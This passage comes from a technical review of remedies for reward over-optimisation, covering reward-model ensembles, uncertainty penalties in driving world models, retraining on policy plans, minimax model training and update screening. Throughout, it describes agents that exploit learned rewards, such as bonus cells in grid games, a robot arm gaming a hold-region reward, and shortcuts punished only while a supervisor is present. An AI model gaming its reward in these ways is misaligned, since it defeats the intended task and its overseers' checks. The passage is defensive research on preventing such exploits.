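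$$R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i \hat R_i, \qquad R_{\text{variance}} = \frac1k\sum_i \hat R_i - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i(\hat R_i)$$

To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels wrong.

When a policy's best answer was chosen from up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious score showed any over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were wrong. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with wrong ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't end it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 ended it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. An ensemble therefore allowed the policy to move much further from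 its starting point before the reward became unreliable.

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues reported a less hopeful result with human preference data. Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, especially when the members were pretrained separately. Using the ensemble's lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. None of these methods removed the exploits that worked across the ensemble, such as list-style answers.

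As in the more favourable experiment, the labels for driving reward models come from a program rather than from people. But an ensemble with five separate image networks would take about five times the memory and computation of a single network.

Later work on language models has looked for alternatives to full ensembles that need less compute. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), these include putting several small heads on one shared network, building ensembles whose members differ only in small added sets of weights, and averaging the weights of several trained models into one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) studies how to estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. The more of the network ensemble members share, however, the more blind spots they have in common.

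### Uncertainty penalties in driving

Driving researchers have used uncertainty in this way since at least 2021, mostly with world models that predict positions and speeds instead of images. *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) trains an ensemble of such models on recorded driving. Its planner uses them to predict how traffic will respond to each possible action. A pessimistic version adds up each model's predicted rewards and plans only with the model that predicts the lowest total.

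One study tested a pessimistic planner on recordings from a busy American motorway and on left turns across traffic in the CARLA simulator. Pessimism made the planner worse in familiar scenes, though it seemed to help in unfamiliar ones. This is to be expected, since a penalty restricts the planner everywhere but helps only where the model is wrong.

*UMBRELLA* also separates two kinds of uncertainty. One is the unpredictability of traffic, such as whether a car in the next lane will cut in, which remains however much data the model has. The other arises when the model has seen few similar scenes, and more data can fix it. MOPO's estimate is meant to cover both, so it could discourage a policy from entering a busy intersection even when the model predicts the risks there accurately. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023)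 deals mainly with the unpredictability of traffic and does not use a world model. Its policy estimates uncertainty as it drives and plans cautiously where uncertainty is high.

Another option is to stop using a predicted drive once the model becomes too uncertain, as *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) does. The paper reports 42.8% better learning efficiency than a standard method with no world model, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of stopping early from that of having a world model.

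*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2026) trains a policy to reduce congestion at a simulated motorway merge, where 15% of the cars follow it. Seven networks predict the traffic up to five steps ahead. To limit exploitation of their errors, the method both subtracts half of their disagreement from the reward and ends a prediction when disagreement reaches a level that only 5% of the validation data exceeded. Average travel time fell from 145.8 seconds to 117.0, compared with 107.9 for a policy trained directly in the simulator. Liu and colleagues didn't test the system without the penalty, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown.

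Their results show that a model can predict its own reconstructions accurately and still be wrong about the real traffic. The system first reconstructs the state of the traffic from what individual cars observe, then learns to predict the next reconstructed state. Training on the physics of traffic flow only slightly reduced the average error against the system's own reconstructions, from 0.019 to 0.016, but it reduced the error against the true traffic from 0.412 to 0.095. Seven networks that learn from the same faulty reconstruction could therefore agree closely with each other and all be wrong about the true traffic.

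Researchers can also reward disagreement instead of penalising it. *InDRiVE* (2025) rewards a driving policy for reaching situations where its networks disagree, so that it collects data there. This requires a safe place to collect the data, but the data can correct the model's errors, whereas a penalty only steers the policy away from them.

### Retraining on the policy's own plans

On annotated scenes, developers can correct a reward model while the policy trains:

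1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited number of updates.
2. Let the updated policy propose plans in annotated scenes.
3. Grade those plans with the scoring program.
4. Add them to the old training examples, retrain the reward model, and return to the first step.

If the policy has started to clip parked cars, the new examples will include many plans that do so, each with a rule score of 0. The retrained model gives such plans lower scores, and the next updates make the policy less likely to produce them. IRL-VLA's fixed reward model never receives these examples. AD-R1's synthetic crashes also add failures, but developers choose them in advance rather than taking them from the policy's own plans.

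This brings back part of the simulator that the reward model replaced, because the scoring program has to grade every new plan. At the 0.245 seconds per trajectory that Yao and colleagues measured, grading eight new plans in each of NAVSIM's 103,000 training scenes would take about 56 hours on one processor, or under two hours on 32. That is practical between rounds of training. Rounds that are too short make the program part of the training loop again, but the policy may learn the exploit before the next grading if they are too long.

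If an obstacle is missing from the reward model's image features, developers would have to retrain the image network as well as the heads. They also can't use the method on unannotated recordings.

Human comparisons could help there, at least for world models. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people two predicted sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the world model gives to a sequence $\sigma$, training adjusts the model so that

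$$P(\sigma_0 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}$$

matches the answers. The question has to be about realism. In one of their maze examples, a predicted path reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. Someone asked which path does the task better might choose it, and so reinforce the error. A driving version could ask people to reject videos in which an obstacle vanishes, and would need no map or object labels.

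The evidence so far comes from puzzles and simple control tasks, with a program judging the comparisons instead of people. On a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% when they were concentrated where the model was uncertain, and to 93.2% when they were spread evenly. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread comparisons made the original model worse. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 ordinary examples, so the method looks useful only for repairing an existing model.

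### Training the model against the worst policy

Retraining on the policy's plans corrects only the errors that this policy happens to find. Dann and colleagues propose searching for the policy that would expose the largest error, and training the model against it:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

Here $M$ is the real environment, $\hat M$ is the learned model, and $V_\pi$ is the total reward policy $\pi$ collects, with later rewards weighted less. The absolute value makes underrated policies count too, because they are improvements that training would miss.

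The maximum is hard to compute directly, so Dann and colleagues turn it into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A second policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the model's prediction error there. If even the best such policy can collect only a total error of $E^*$, then for every policy

$$\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big| \;\le\; \gamma L\, E^*$$

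where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ limits how sharply the expected reward can change between neighbouring states. In training, a network called a critic estimates the errors, the second policy collects data where they are large, and the model learns from that data.

Another bound depends on the training data. If no policy makes any situation more than $\kappa$ times as common as it is in that data, the average error under any policy is at most $\kappa$ times the average error on the data. In the earlier example, undetected collisions went from 1% of plans to 50%, so $\kappa$ was 50 and the average error grew 50-fold. If a quarter of the training plans had been such collisions, $\kappa$ would have been 2, and the reward model would have had far more examples of them.

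The guarantee is weaker for driving than it looks. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres can take a plan's PDMS from 1 to 0, so $L$ would have to be at least 20 per metre, and a prediction error of a few centimetres would make the bound useless. Dann and colleagues also prove that the alternating training converges, but only if the model and the data collector each perform about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

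The experiments use simulated robots and pendulums. In five tasks, the initial data contained few examples from regions where the motion changes abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. The method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error fell in four tasks and rose in the fifth. However, the comparison model trained only on the initial data, so much of the improvement may come from the new examples of the difficult regions.

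A second experiment is fairer because both methods used a million steps in the real environment. The comparison method collected data with a reward-seeking policy and trained its model by ordinary prediction. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the finished models and tested them in the real environment. Policies trained in the minimax model came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the comparison model failed in three. The methods differ in both data and training loss, so it isn't clear which matters more.

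The same approach extends to learned rewards by also counting the error in the predicted reward. For a reward model that grades each plan once, the adversary would look for plans on which the learned score and the rule score differ most. The scoring program can measure that difference on annotated scenes, so driving is a convenient place to try the method, though Dann and colleagues did not test it there.

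### Rejecting harmful updates

Opryshko and colleagues screen the experiences the policy learns from, without changing the reward or constraining the policy. Their method, modification-considering value learning, checks each new experience that has a surprising reward. It trains two copies of the policy for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the current reward model and value network, both held fixed, to estimate how much reward each copy would collect. If the estimate is lower for the copy trained with the new experience, the method discards that experience.

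If these estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true totals for both copies, accepting an experience can't leave the policy more than $2\varepsilon$ worse than rejecting it would. These losses could still add up over many decisions.

The tests covered the four grid games and three simulated robots. In one game, the agent should push a box upward, but pressing a certain cell earns the agent an extra 5 points, and doing so repeatedly moves the box down. A robot arm that should reach for a target receives 50 points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Agents trained the ordinary way learned such exploits, while agents trained with the new method did about as well as those trained on the intended reward.

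The look-ahead is essential, because a single training step hardly changes behaviour, and comparing the policy before and after one step didn't reliably prevent exploits. In the grid games, each copy trained for 5,000 steps. On the robots, the whole process took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. The method also needs some initial experience without exploits. When it had none in the box game, it did no better than ordinary training.

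In a comparison that resembles IRL-VLA's set-up, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its initial training and let the policy learn from it without any checks. This matched training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so a fixed reward model can be good enough. In another game, where a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present, performance collapsed. One of the ten runs with a four-legged robot showed clear over-optimisation, with the predicted reward rising far above anything achievable while actual performance collapsed.

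A driving version of the method could run the scoring program after each batch of updates and undo the batch if the rule score on separate annotated scenes falls. The learned reward model couldn't be used for this check, because an exploit of that model already has a high learned score and would pass. TOAD's second scorer rejects single plans in a similar way.

### Matching remedies to errors

The right remedy depends on whether the reward model's errors are random, systematic or copied from the scoring rule:

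| Type of error | Remedies that address it | Remedies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Random | More scenes per update; averaging several reward models | Searching for the worst policy, if the errors are noise that no data can predict |
| Systematic, and reward models disagree | Uncertainty penalties; labels for the plans in dispute | The score of a single reward model |
| Systematic, and reward models agree | Retraining on the policy's plans; minimax training; a KL penalty until the error is found | Ensembles |
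| Copied from the scoring rule | A better rule; grades from another source; imitation of human drivers | More labels from the same rule; ensembles trained on them; vetoes by the same rule |

Retraining the reward model on the policy's plans seems the best first step for systematic errors on annotated scenes. It corrects the errors instead of just keeping the policy away from them, and the scoring program can label the plans without new human work. On unannotated recordings, developers would have to rely on uncertainty penalties and limits on the policy, neither of which can remove an error that every reward model shares.

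Retraining can't fix an error copied from the rule, such as the lack of a penalty for running stop signs. An imitation term still pulls the policy towards stopping, since human drivers usually stop, but a large enough reward for progress can outweigh it.
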